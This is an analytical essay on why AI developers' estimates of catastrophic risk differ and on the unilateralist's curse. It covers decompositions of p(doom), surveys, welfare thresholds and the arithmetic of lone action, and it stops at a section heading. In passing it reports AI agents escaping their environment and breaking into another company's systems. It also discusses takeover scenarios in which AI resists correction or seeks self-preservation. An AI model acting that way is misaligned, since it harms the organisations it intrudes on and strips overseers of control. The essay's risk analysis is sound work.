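# Divergent Risk Beliefs Among AI Developers and the Unilateralist's Curse

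## How AI developers' estimates of catastrophic risk differ

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely their work is to cause a catastrophe, which usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some prominent researchers put the chance below one in ten thousand, while others, including senior staff at these companies, put it above one in ten. Each company decides largely for itself whether to train a more capable model, but a catastrophe would affect everyone, including those who thought the work too dangerous. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, they do harmful things too often, because the agent with the highest estimate of an act's value decides whether it happens.

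The severity of the unilateralist's curse depends on how much developers' risk estimates differ. This is harder to determine than it appears from headlines, because people who quote percentages are often answering different questions.

### The developers and their choices

Frontier developers are the companies whose AI models are among the most capable. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) compete with them, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are some months behind.

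ABC7 San Francisco's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes two broad fears, that a self-improving AI will end up controlling people and that a rogue state or criminal group will use AI to do enormous harm. It also says there is no widely accepted estimate of when either might happen and no consensus on how likely either is.

A developer that fears such outcomes can race, pause or pace. Racing means developing more capable AI as fast as possible. Pausing means stopping capability increases for a time, with the freedom to resume later. Pacing means raising capability slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", but that pacing does not mean stopping.

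AI developers have recently tried both pausing and pacing their work. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Anthropic's recent measures look more like pacing. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of the company's next model by at least six weeks, and that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The line between the two is blurry, since a six-week delay is a short pause for one model while other work continues. Defining pacing for a whole industry is harder still. The Information's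 *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes three competing proposals that Altman presented to employees, and predicts that getting all the frontier developers to agree on any of them will be difficult.

### What a risk estimate has to specify

A risk estimate is a developer's probability that a stated course of AI development ends in catastrophe. The popular shorthand, "p(doom)", omits most of what a usable estimate needs: the event, the period, whose action is in question and what the alternative is.

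Estimates of catastrophic risk can differ because they cover different events. Semafor's summary of Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI disaster listed AI seizing power, autocratic states using it for repression, and individuals creating bioweapons. Someone who counts only extinction would leave out much of that list and could give a far lower number without disagreeing with Amodei about any of these risks.

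The period an estimate covers matters just as much. Suppose a researcher gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years. If the risk continues at the same rate, the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 54 percent. If all of the risk falls in the next decade, because by then people will have either solved the problem or gone extinct, the chance by 2100 is still 10 percent. So "10 percent this decade" and "50 percent this century" may express the same belief or very different ones, depending on how much risk each researcher expects after the first decade.

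Then there are the conditions. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the probability into steps. Let $p_1$ be the chance that transformative AI arrives in the chosen period, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Let $p_2$ be the chance that such AI, once here, takes over the important decisions. Let $p_3$ be the chance that its goals then conflict with human flourishing, and $p_4$ the chance that goals which were good at first go wrong later and the AI resists correction. Once AI has taken over, there are two routes to disaster, and the square bracket adds them up:

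$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 p_2 \,[\,p_3 + (1-p_3)\,p_4\,]$$

Someone who has no idea how likely each step is, and so assigns every step a probability of one half, gets an overall risk of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19 percent. The same person's estimate of the risk *given that transformative AI arrives* is twice as high, at 37.5 percent, because the first step drops out. If a journalist printed both numbers side by side, they would seem to show a disagreement, even though they follow from the same beliefs.

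Developers can also give similar totals while disagreeing about the steps that lead to them. Growiec and Prettner construct one set of steps to match the range Amodei has given and another to match Musk's. These steps are the economists' own guesses, and neither executive has endorsed them. In the Amodei scenario, a takeover has a 30 percent chance of happening and is likely to go badly if it does, for a total risk of 20 percent. In the Musk scenario, a takeover is 80 percent likely but will probably turn out fine, for a total of 15 percent. Two developers who held those views would quote nearly the same number but want quite different safety research.

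When people estimate catastrophic risk, they most often leave out how the risk would change if developers acted differently. Suppose a company's leaders think the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if everyone carries on, 18 percent if their company alone stops, and 5 percent if all developers stop. All three are honest estimates, but an interviewer who asks for their "p(doom)" will hear only the first. Stopping alone would lower the risk by 2 percentage points, while a joint stop would lower it by 15.

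### The stated probabilities

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems' goals match what people intend), gave the most precise recent figure from inside a frontier developer. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, Axios reported. The estimate specifies an event and a period, but not what Anthropic and its rivals do in the meantime.

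Most other estimates for company leaders are less carefully documented. Growiec and Prettner took theirs from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, so the figures are second-hand and come without the questions that prompted them. The list gives 10 to 25 percent for Amodei, 10 to 20 percent for Musk, and 5 to 50 percent for Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual tasks.) Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, is listed at below 0.01 percent. Growiec and Prettner's text also includes Altman among the leaders at roughly 10 to 25 percent, but their table has no entry for him.

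Other statements include no probability. In January 2023, Altman said the bad case was "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*), which describes how bad the outcome would be but not how likely it is. Also in 2023, Altman, Amodei and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which someone could sign whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent.

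*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Loss of control need not mean extinction, and "very near term" is presumably shorter than Hubinger's decade. ABC7 San Francisco reports that Amodei gave a different warning that month, that a swarm of AI agents might become capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months if companies do not put more time into safeguards.

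| Who | When | Event and period | Stated chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then Meta | listed by April 2026 | "p(doom)", usually extinction this century | under 0.01% | Growiec and Prettner |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | listed by April 2026 | "p(doom)" | 5–50% | Growiec and Prettner |
| Elon Musk, xAI | listed by April 2026 | "p(doom)" | 10–20% | Growiec and Prettner |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | listed by April 2026 | "p(doom)" | 10–25% | Growiec and Prettner |
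| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans, within ten years | above 10% | Axios |
| Paul Christiano, formerly US government | September 2026 | irreversible loss of control, very near term | "meaningful risk" | Chivers |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI agents able to take over the internet, 6–12 months, without more safeguards | "might" | ABC7 San Francisco |

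LeCun's estimate differs from the others by a factor of at least 500, which differences in definition or time period can't plausibly explain. The spread among the other estimates may be largely due to wording. Nearly all of these people come from Western laboratories, so the range across all frontier developers could well be wider. Statements about capability are no substitute for risk estimates. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, invoked the arrival of AGI in September 2026, which is compatible with any estimate of risk.

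The labels "optimist" and "pessimist" are also a poor guide to developers' estimates. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complains that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk rose to prominence in 2023 and 2024 and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, yet his own listed estimate starts at 10 percent. The labels can only mean here that a developer's risk estimate is lower or higher than another's, and neither implies that the estimate is wrong.

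### What surveys of researchers add

Leaders who speak up are self-selected, so surveys of ordinary researchers are a useful check. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is now dated. In October 2023, it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those contacted. Of these, 1,321 were asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent, but 47 percent answered 10 percent or more, so the median poorly represents the many respondents who gave much higher estimates.

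A second group of 661 researchers answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by *human inability to control* advanced AI. Their median was 10 percent, higher than the median for the broader question. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that contains it, so the wording accounts for part of these numbers. Many researchers probably work out a probability on the spot rather than report one they already hold.

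Estimates also depend on who is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a median probability of 0.38 percent to extinction caused by AI by 2100. The AI experts in that study gave 3 percent.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, about one in six worked in industry, and 9 percent were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers fell into two clusters. People in the first cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs", and that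 catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control on their own.

The tool cluster also knew less about safety research. Across the whole sample, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals will all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. Field suggests that explaining such concepts more clearly should come first. That may be right, but the correlation between familiarity and concern can't show it, because people who worry about AI also go on to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in the subject, so the recruitment itself tied familiarity to concern. The sample also has fewer than twenty people from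 industry, which makes it better evidence of how beliefs relate to one another than of what frontier developers think. Despite the split between the clusters, 77 percent of all respondents thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested whether optimists and pessimists about AI disagree because they want different things, a difference that evidence could not resolve. They studied 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show on which many AI leaders have appeared. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and to classify the premises as current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values. They then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one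 from a different speaker. In the 7,526 pairs whose conclusions contradicted each other, they looked for root disagreements, which are those that would remain if the two speakers settled everything else.

Causal claims made up 40 percent of the roots and forecasts 26 percent, both well above the shares expected from how often guests used such premises. Current facts made up 19 percent, half the expected share, and values only 11 percent.

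LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but disagree about how it will develop. LeCun expects capability to grow gradually, safety measures to keep pace, and many good AI systems to contain the bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and argues that extinction would leave no second chance. LeCun also points out that people have developed countermeasures to every past technology. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that this history includes only disasters that somebody survived.

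Koçak and colleagues had two reviewers check 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and people may argue in public from premises that did not form their opinions, but the result fits the rest of the evidence. It is also mildly good news, because evidence can change forecasts and causal claims. However, the deciding forecast, whether the first serious failure will be recoverable, may be tested only once.

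### From a risk estimate to a decision

To decide whether to pause, a developer needs both a risk estimate and an action threshold, which is the estimated risk above which it would rather pause than go on. The threshold depends on the developer's beliefs, the stakes, and what rivals will do.

Growiec and Prettner calculate how much the stakes alone can move it. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses for all of humanity. Without transformative AI, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year for ever. With it, consumption grows by, say, 30 percent a year, but there is a probability $p$ that the AI is misaligned and everyone dies at once. If $W_0$ is total welfare without the AI and $W_{AI}$ is welfare with a safe one, the planner is indifferent when $(1-p)\,W_{AI} = W_0$. The threshold is therefore

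$$p^* = 1 - \frac{W_0}{W_{AI}}$$

The acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner try values from 0.7 to 2, a range that covers the empirical estimates. With future welfare discounted at 3 percent a year, a planner with a coefficient of 1 accepts an extinction risk of up to about 45 percent. At 1.5 the threshold drops to 0.28 percent. (The paper's text misprints this as 0.0028 percent, but its table gives the correct figure.) At 2 it is about 0.001 percent, and at 0.7 the planner builds the AI at any risk short of certainty.

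The result changes sharply between coefficients of 1 and 1.5 because welfare has a ceiling only when the coefficient is above 1. At 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so a large enough increase in consumption can justify an enormous risk. Above 1, people at today's level of consumption are already very close to the ceiling. At 1.5, even unlimited consumption from the first day would raise total welfare by less than half a percent in this model, which is too little to justify risking everything.

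Given the same 15 percent risk estimate, one such planner builds and the other refuses, even though they agree about every fact and forecast. The range of defensible thresholds is wider than the range of stated probabilities, which suggests that the public argument over p(doom) misses much of the disagreement that matters. Growiec and Prettner prefer coefficients above 1, and by that standard the leaders' listed figures are far too high to justify going ahead. They also warn that the choice may fall to a few executives and politicians who are unusually willing to take risks.

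The planner chooses between a world with the AI and a world without it, but if a company stops, its rivals may build the same thing anyway. In the invented example above, stopping alone improved safety by 2 points. A company that sees its choice this way can have a very high threshold and still care a great deal about extinction. Individuals face the same choice on a smaller scale. Hubinger publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon, a colleague who resigned over the danger, and still leads a team at the company Coxon left.

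### How far to trust what developers say

All this assumes that public statements reflect belief, but they may overstate or understate it. A warning that one's product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which could help a company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports Coxon's reply to that suspicion, which was that he left two months before his equity would have vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That makes his sincerity more credible, but it doesn't bear on whether the warning is accurate.

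The opposite suspicion is that companies voice concern about AI risk but oppose rules that would address it. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of this and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI's public statements have also varied in tone. In June 2026 the company described itself as optimistic about AI and "clear-eyed about the risks". In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The break-in at Hugging Face came to light between the two statements, so the shift may be an honest change of mind. It may also be because the first was a corporate statement and the second a scientist's own essay.

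Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, said in September that more senior employees at AI developers were generally more concerned. If so, the people with the most influence over the AI race are also among the most worried about it. But this is one insider's impression, and Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that seniority made little difference among AI researchers in general.

A developer's actions are harder to fake than its answers in an interview, and Anthropic presumably gave something up by delaying for six weeks. But actions show only whether a developer's risk estimate is above or below the threshold. A developer that goes ahead may think the risk is tiny, or may think it is large but expect its rivals to take it anyway.

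## The unilateralist's curse and its arithmetic

The unilateralist's curse is separate from competitive pressure, which leads a developer to go ahead because its rivals would do so anyway. The curse would remain even if every developer cared only about the common good and none gained anything by being first.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) set out the argument with a short mathematical model in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Their examples range from geoengineering to a sports team whose surprise party fails because one player tells the coach, and they did not have AI developers particularly in mind.

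### How the probability grows

In the model, $N$ agents each consider the same initiative. Its true value to the common good, $V^*$, can be positive or negative and is the same whoever carries it out. Each agent has only an estimate of this value, $V^* + d$, where $d$ is a random error. The errors are independent and follow the same distribution, and $F(x)$ is the chance that an error is no larger than $x$. An agent carries out the initiative if its estimate is positive.

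Now suppose that the initiative is harmful, so that $V^*$ is negative. An agent acts by mistake only if its error exceeds $-V^*$, which is just enough to lift the estimate above zero. The chance of that is $1 - F(-V^*)$, and the chance that the agent correctly holds back is $F(-V^*)$. Because the errors are independent, the chance that all $N$ agents hold back is $F(-V^*)$ multiplied by itself $N$ times. The chance that at least one of them acts is whatever remains:

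$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N$$

Bostrom and colleagues work with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An initiative with $V^* = -1$ is therefore about as harmful as a typical error in judging it is large. A single agent holds back with probability $F(1) = 0.841$, and so goes ahead by mistake 16 percent of the time. For four agents the chance that someone acts is $1 - 0.841^4$, or 49.9 percent, and for five it is 58 percent. (The paper has the probability "passing 50%" at four agents, which is a harmless rounding.)

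The same formula gives the chance that at least one agent carries out a harmful initiative for other group sizes and other degrees of harm:

| Agents | Mild harm ($V^* = -0.5$) | Moderate harm ($V^* = -1$) | Serious harm ($V^* = -2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 77% | 49.9% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |

Very harmful initiatives are easier to recognise, so agents carry them out less often. Milder ones happen more often but do less harm each time. The expected loss is the chance that someone acts multiplied by the harm, and for five agents it is greatest when $V^*$ is close to −1. Good initiatives almost always go ahead in this model. If $V^* = +1$, nothing happens only if all five agents badly underestimate it, and the chance of that is about one in ten thousand.

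The model concerns the value of an act, while AI developers argue about risk. If developers agree on the stakes, it is easy to translate one into the other, since the developer with the lowest risk estimate has the highest estimate of the project's value. Suppose they all think a new generation of models is worth building only if the risk of catastrophe is below 20 percent, their shared action threshold. Suppose also that the best possible reading of the evidence would put the risk at 30 percent, and that the developers' own estimates scatter independently around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each developer then has a 16 percent chance of estimating the risk at below 20 percent. With five developers, the chance that at least one does so and starts building is 58 percent.

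Better judgment helps, but only partly. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign on behalf of AI systems, gives the example of ten organisations that each judge hard cases correctly 90 percent of the time. The chance that all ten get a given case right is only about 35 percent. If internal and external criticism together cut each organisation's error rate from 10 percent to 3 percent, that chance would rise to 74 percent, but about one harmful initiative in four would still go ahead.

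### What the curse does and does not need

Nobody in the model is selfish. Self-interest can also produce bad decisions when it diverges from the common good, but the usual remedy is to change the incentives. The curse would remain even if the incentives were perfect. Some later writing blurs this distinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic study of the race to AGI, uses "unilateralist's curse" for an effect in which developers who distrust a rival's safety work race harder the more they fear ruin. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, by contrast, the pessimists hold back and the optimist acts.

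The agents have no bias towards action either. Their errors average zero, and each agent is as likely to underestimate the initiative's value as to overestimate it. The group leans towards action only because one large enough overestimate triggers the initiative, however many other agents underestimate its value. A general bias towards caution would reduce the problem without removing it. If every agent's estimates ran half a unit too low, five agents would still carry out the initiative with $V^* = -1$ about 29 percent of the time, and twenty agents would do so 75 percent of the time.

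The errors must be at least partly independent. If all the agents made the same error, the chance of a mistaken act would stay at the 16 percent of a single agent. The errors must also be large enough to make a harmful initiative look worthwhile. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), proves that the chance of a mistaken act approaches certainty as the group grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the initiative's harm exceeds it. Some acts are so plainly disastrous that no well-meaning person could misjudge them. Building more capable AI is not obviously one of these, given how widely prominent researchers' risk estimates differ.

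Agents can sometimes undo a mistake, which weakens the curse, but some mistakes can't be undone. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two shipped from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues offer this as a clear case of a harmful unilateral act. It shows that one person's small act can cause great harm, but it fits the rest of the model only loosely. Nobody knows how many other landowners had considered importing rabbits and decided against it, and Austin was partly motivated by hunting, whereas the model assumes that agents act for the common good.

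### Auctions and juries

Economists knew a version of this problem long before 2016. When several companies bid for an oil field, each estimates how much oil is there. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest one tends to win, and it has probably overestimated. This is the winner's curse, and it gets worse with more bidders. The mathematics is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, but an auction winner who overpays bears the loss and has reason to bid more carefully next time, whereas a unilateralist's mistake harms everyone.

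The model is also closely related to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result usually cited in favor of group decisions. If each member of a group is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. The average of their estimates likewise becomes more accurate. With five agents and the same errors as before, the average typically misses the true value by about 0.45. The highest estimate overshoots it by 1.16 on average, and that overshoot grows with each added agent.

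The group has good information but uses it poorly. If the five agents acted on their average estimate, they would carry out the initiative with $V^* = -1$ about 1 percent of the time. When each decides alone, at least one of them carries it out 58 percent of the time.

### The spoiler case

When an initiative needs everyone to take part, the problem is reversed, because any one party can block it. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel agreed to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Only one giantess refused, and Baldr stayed in the underworld. Bostrom and colleagues also point to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may come from honest disagreement about what a resolution would do.

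The same arithmetic applies, with the sign reversed, when any one agent can block an initiative that would do good. If $V^* = +1$, each of five agents recognises that the initiative is good 84 percent of the time, but all five do so only 42 percent of the time. The other 58 percent of the time, at least one agent refuses and the initiative fails.

A pause in AI development is this kind of initiative if it works only when every developer joins. The developer who values the pause least can then prevent or end it, however sure the others are. That will often be the optimist, although a developer with a high risk estimate may also refuse if it expects the pause to fail. The spoiler case and the original curse can describe the same event. When one developer races and the others would rather stop, we can describe it as pursuing a harmful project alone or as spoiling a beneficial pause.

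A unanimity rule should somewhat reassure people who doubt that a pause is a good idea. If a pause would do harm, with a value of −1, the rule almost guarantees that it will not happen, because all five developers would have to misjudge it as beneficial. But the rule does not guard against the opposite mistake of failing to pause when a pause would do good.

Once everyone has agreed to a pause, they also have to keep to it. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical study of how binding agreements form, points out that sovereign parties almost always need every signature to make an agreement, while any single party can usually leave. The Paris climate agreement, for example, has a withdrawal clause. A pause with the same rules would fail if even one member judged it not worthwhile at any review. If five developers made fresh, independent estimates on two occasions, a pause worth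 +1 would fail 82 percent of the time, the same as with ten developers judging once. Real developers would carry many of their errors over from one occasion to the next, so that figure is an upper limit for two reviews, but a long pause would still give the least convinced developer more than one chance to leave.

Unanimity and unilateral action are two ends of a range. If a pause could survive one holdout, it would fail only when at least two of the five developers misjudged it, and its chance of failure would drop from 58 to 18 percent. Whether it could survive depends on who the holdout is. The other developers could probably tolerate a holdout two years behind the frontier for some time, but not one that was in the lead.

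### Judging as if one's own estimate were the highest

Agents who can talk to one another can avoid the curse in several ways, such as pooling their evidence or putting the question to a vote. Under a theorem of Robert Aumann's, ideally rational agents with the same starting beliefs would reach the same estimate if they pooled their evidence. Even an agent who cannot consult anyone can correct for the curse.

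To correct for the curse, an agent should estimate the initiative's value on the assumption that nobody else thinks it worth doing. The agent's choice makes a difference only if everyone else holds back, since otherwise the initiative happens anyway. In that case its own estimate is the highest in the group, and the highest estimate is probably too high. Careful bidders at auctions make the same correction when they bid less than their own estimate of an object's value, which economists call bid shading.

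To see how large the correction should be, suppose that initiatives vary in value around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that estimates have errors of the same size. An agent on its own estimates an initiative's value at +1. Its prior expectation was zero, and the prior and the estimate are equally reliable, so it should expect a value halfway between them, 0.5, and go ahead.

With three more agents, all of whom would act on any estimate above 1, the first agent's choice makes a difference only if all three have estimates of 1 or lower. Each of those estimates alone lowers the expected value only modestly, but together they bring it down to about zero for an agent whose own estimate is exactly 1. That agent should therefore be indifferent between acting and holding back, which makes 1 the right threshold for a group of four.

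In general, the best common bar $T$ for $N$ agents satisfies

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} V\, g(V)\, f(T-V)\, F(T-V)^{N-1}\, dV = 0$$

Here $g(V)$ is how likely each possible value was before any evidence, $f(T-V)$ is the likelihood of the error that would produce an estimate of exactly $T$, and $F(T-V)^{N-1}$ is the chance that all the other agents' estimates fall below $T$. The equation sets the bar $T$ so that an agent whose estimate is exactly $T$, when all the others are lower, expects a value of zero. The bar is zero for a single agent, and Bostrom and colleagues put it at 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

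With four agents and a bar of 1, the chance that someone carries out the initiative with $V^* = -1$ falls from 49.9 percent to about 9 percent. But the higher bar also makes the agents miss 6 percent of initiatives worth +1, which they would almost never miss if they trusted their own estimates.

In the earlier example, the developers would build if they put the risk of catastrophe below 20 percent. Suppose the true risk of such projects varies around 20 percent, with the same spread of 10 percentage points as the errors. A lone developer should keep its threshold at 20 percent. With two developers, each should lower it to about 15 percent, and with four, each should lower it to 10 percent. They need stronger evidence of safety only because others could also act, not because they have become more pessimistic or value safety more highly.

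The exact figures depend on assumptions that no real developer could check. Every agent has to know how many others there are, how initiatives vary in value and how large the errors tend to be. The errors have to be independent, and all the agents have to use the same bar. A developer that corrects its judgment alone lowers the risk by about as much as if it had left the group. If one of four agents adopts the bar of 1 and the other three keep trusting their own estimates, the chance that the harmful initiative goes ahead falls only from 49.9 percent to 42 percent.

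The correction does not require anyone to act against their own aims. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that when identical agents share the same goals and cannot communicate, the best strategy for all of them to follow is also a Nash equilibrium, so no agent could improve the outcome by departing from it alone.

### Whether rational agents escape

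*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, argues that rational agents can correct for the curse, so it afflicts only those who ignore what they can infer from their own choice being decisive. The essay accepts Bostrom and colleagues' formal result but objects to casual discussion of the curse, which often makes it sound like something that happens to any group of well-meaning agents.

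The essay imagines $n$ scientists who have each discovered how to make a dangerous virus and are deciding whether to publish. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad overall. Each scientist has an impression of which it is, and the impression is correct with probability $p$. Suppose that everyone publishes whenever their impression is favourable. A scientist with a favourable impression whose choice makes a difference can then infer that the other $n-1$ all had unfavourable ones. Given all that, the chance that publication would be good is

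$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{p}{1-p}\right)^{n-2}}$$

If four scientists each publish whenever their own impression is favourable, one scientist's choice matters only when the other three have unfavourable impressions. If each is independently right 75 percent of the time, and publishing was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, the only scientist with a favourable impression has a 10 percent chance of being right. That scientist should stay silent, so a group of rational altruists cannot all follow the rule of publishing on a favourable impression.

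Having every scientist stay silent doesn't work either. If everyone stays silent whatever they think, the silence of the others carries no information, so a scientist with a favourable impression should trust that impression and publish. The solution is to randomise. If there are fifteen scientists and each is right 75 percent of the time, each one with a favourable impression should publish with a probability of about 15 percent.

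The essay's formulas imply that if publication would be harmful, the fifteen rational scientists still publish about 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if they simply followed their impressions. If publication would be beneficial, they fail to publish 18 percent of the time. Overall, they make the wrong decision in about 30 percent of cases, while a single scientist deciding for everyone would be wrong in only 25 percent. Adding more scientists barely helps, because the chance of harmful publication levels off at 42 percent. The essay calls these rational agents "still rather lousy" and recommends a majority vote.

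Bostrom and colleagues had already described the correction, so the disagreement is over whether people use it. Bostrom's group expected it to be infeasible in most cases, because people have limited powers of calculation and the value of an initiative seldom comes as a single number that agents can compare. The essay is more hopeful. It cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues which found that firms bidding in US federal auctions avoided the winner's curse impressively well. But a developer estimating the risk of human extinction doesn't get the practice those firms get from bidding repeatedly and losing money when they overpay.

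Laboratory evidence mostly supports the doubters. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares theoretical predictions with a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which people bid for an object whose value only the seller knew. Owners of valuable objects turn down low offers, so a seller's acceptance is evidence about the object's value. In a version where ignoring this evidence would lead people to bid too much, they bid 3.78 on average, compared with 3.00 for fully rational bidders. In a version where ignoring it would lead them to bid too little, they bid 0.74 instead of 1.00. Where ignoring it made no difference, they bid 2.03, close to the rational 2.00. The bidders erred because they failed to consider what it would mean for their offer to succeed, not simply because they were greedy or reckless. Unilateralists need to consider the same question about their own actions.

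*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test. It reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including scenario studies with AI researchers and elected policymakers, and games for money with members of the public. Participants usually acted too readily, on prospects that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. But people also dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and this reduced the excess action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

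One of the games shows how the two tendencies depend on group size. A prize is in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each member gets a private hint and knows how reliable it is. In *Unilateralist* (2025), a student, Baldava, built a simulation of this game from Lewis and colleagues' data. By Baldava's fit, members of a group of three insist on B when a hint pointing to B meets a reliability threshold that averages 76 percent, which is almost exactly the best possible threshold. In a group of forty the best threshold is 96 percent, but members still act at 77 percent. Raising the prize from one cent to a dollar raises their threshold by about four percentage points, whatever the size of the group.

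For a group of eight, roughly the number of frontier AI developers, the same fit gives about 88 percent for the best rule and 80 percent for people's behaviour with the larger prize. A dollar is a poor stand-in for human survival, and a chief executive may fear sole responsibility much more than a player does. But players differed widely in how much certainty they demanded, and in this kind of game the least demanding player matters most.

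### Institutions and the historical record

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument and asked how often it matters in practice. Armstrong argued that societies have built institutions that cope with individual error, so people can often follow their own optimistic judgment without doing much harm. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage of development, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Markets need entrepreneurs who believe in ideas that most people think worthless. A single city is unlikely to start cooling the planet over the objections of the rest of the world, even if it could afford to.

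Armstrong made exceptions for new technologies, areas with weak regulation, and very rare disasters, for which society has had no chance to prepare. Future AI, though not the AI of 2016, fell under all three. So AI developers can't use the response as an excuse to ignore the curse. It does suggest that the strength of the institutions around them matters more than how cleverly each developer reasons.

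*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, raises a more hostile objection based on history. It lists people whose unilateral acts turned out well, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who pressed doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. It argues that pressure to conform already discourages such acts, and that a general rule against them would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks have often driven progress, although they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority.

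Their 2013 working paper adds the less comfortable possibility that humanity has been lucky. A gambler who wins many independent bets probably has a sound strategy. But if the bets all depend on the same thing, such as whether new knowledge tends to be beneficial, they amount to one large bet, and winning it is weak evidence that it was wise.

A commenter on the essay raised a different problem with the historical cases. The curse assumes that everyone involved wants the same outcome and disagrees only about how to reach it. But Galileo and the Catholic Church wanted different outcomes, and so did Daniel Ellsberg and many of the officials who had kept the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War secret before he leaked them.

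## Whether the most optimistic AI developer sets the pace

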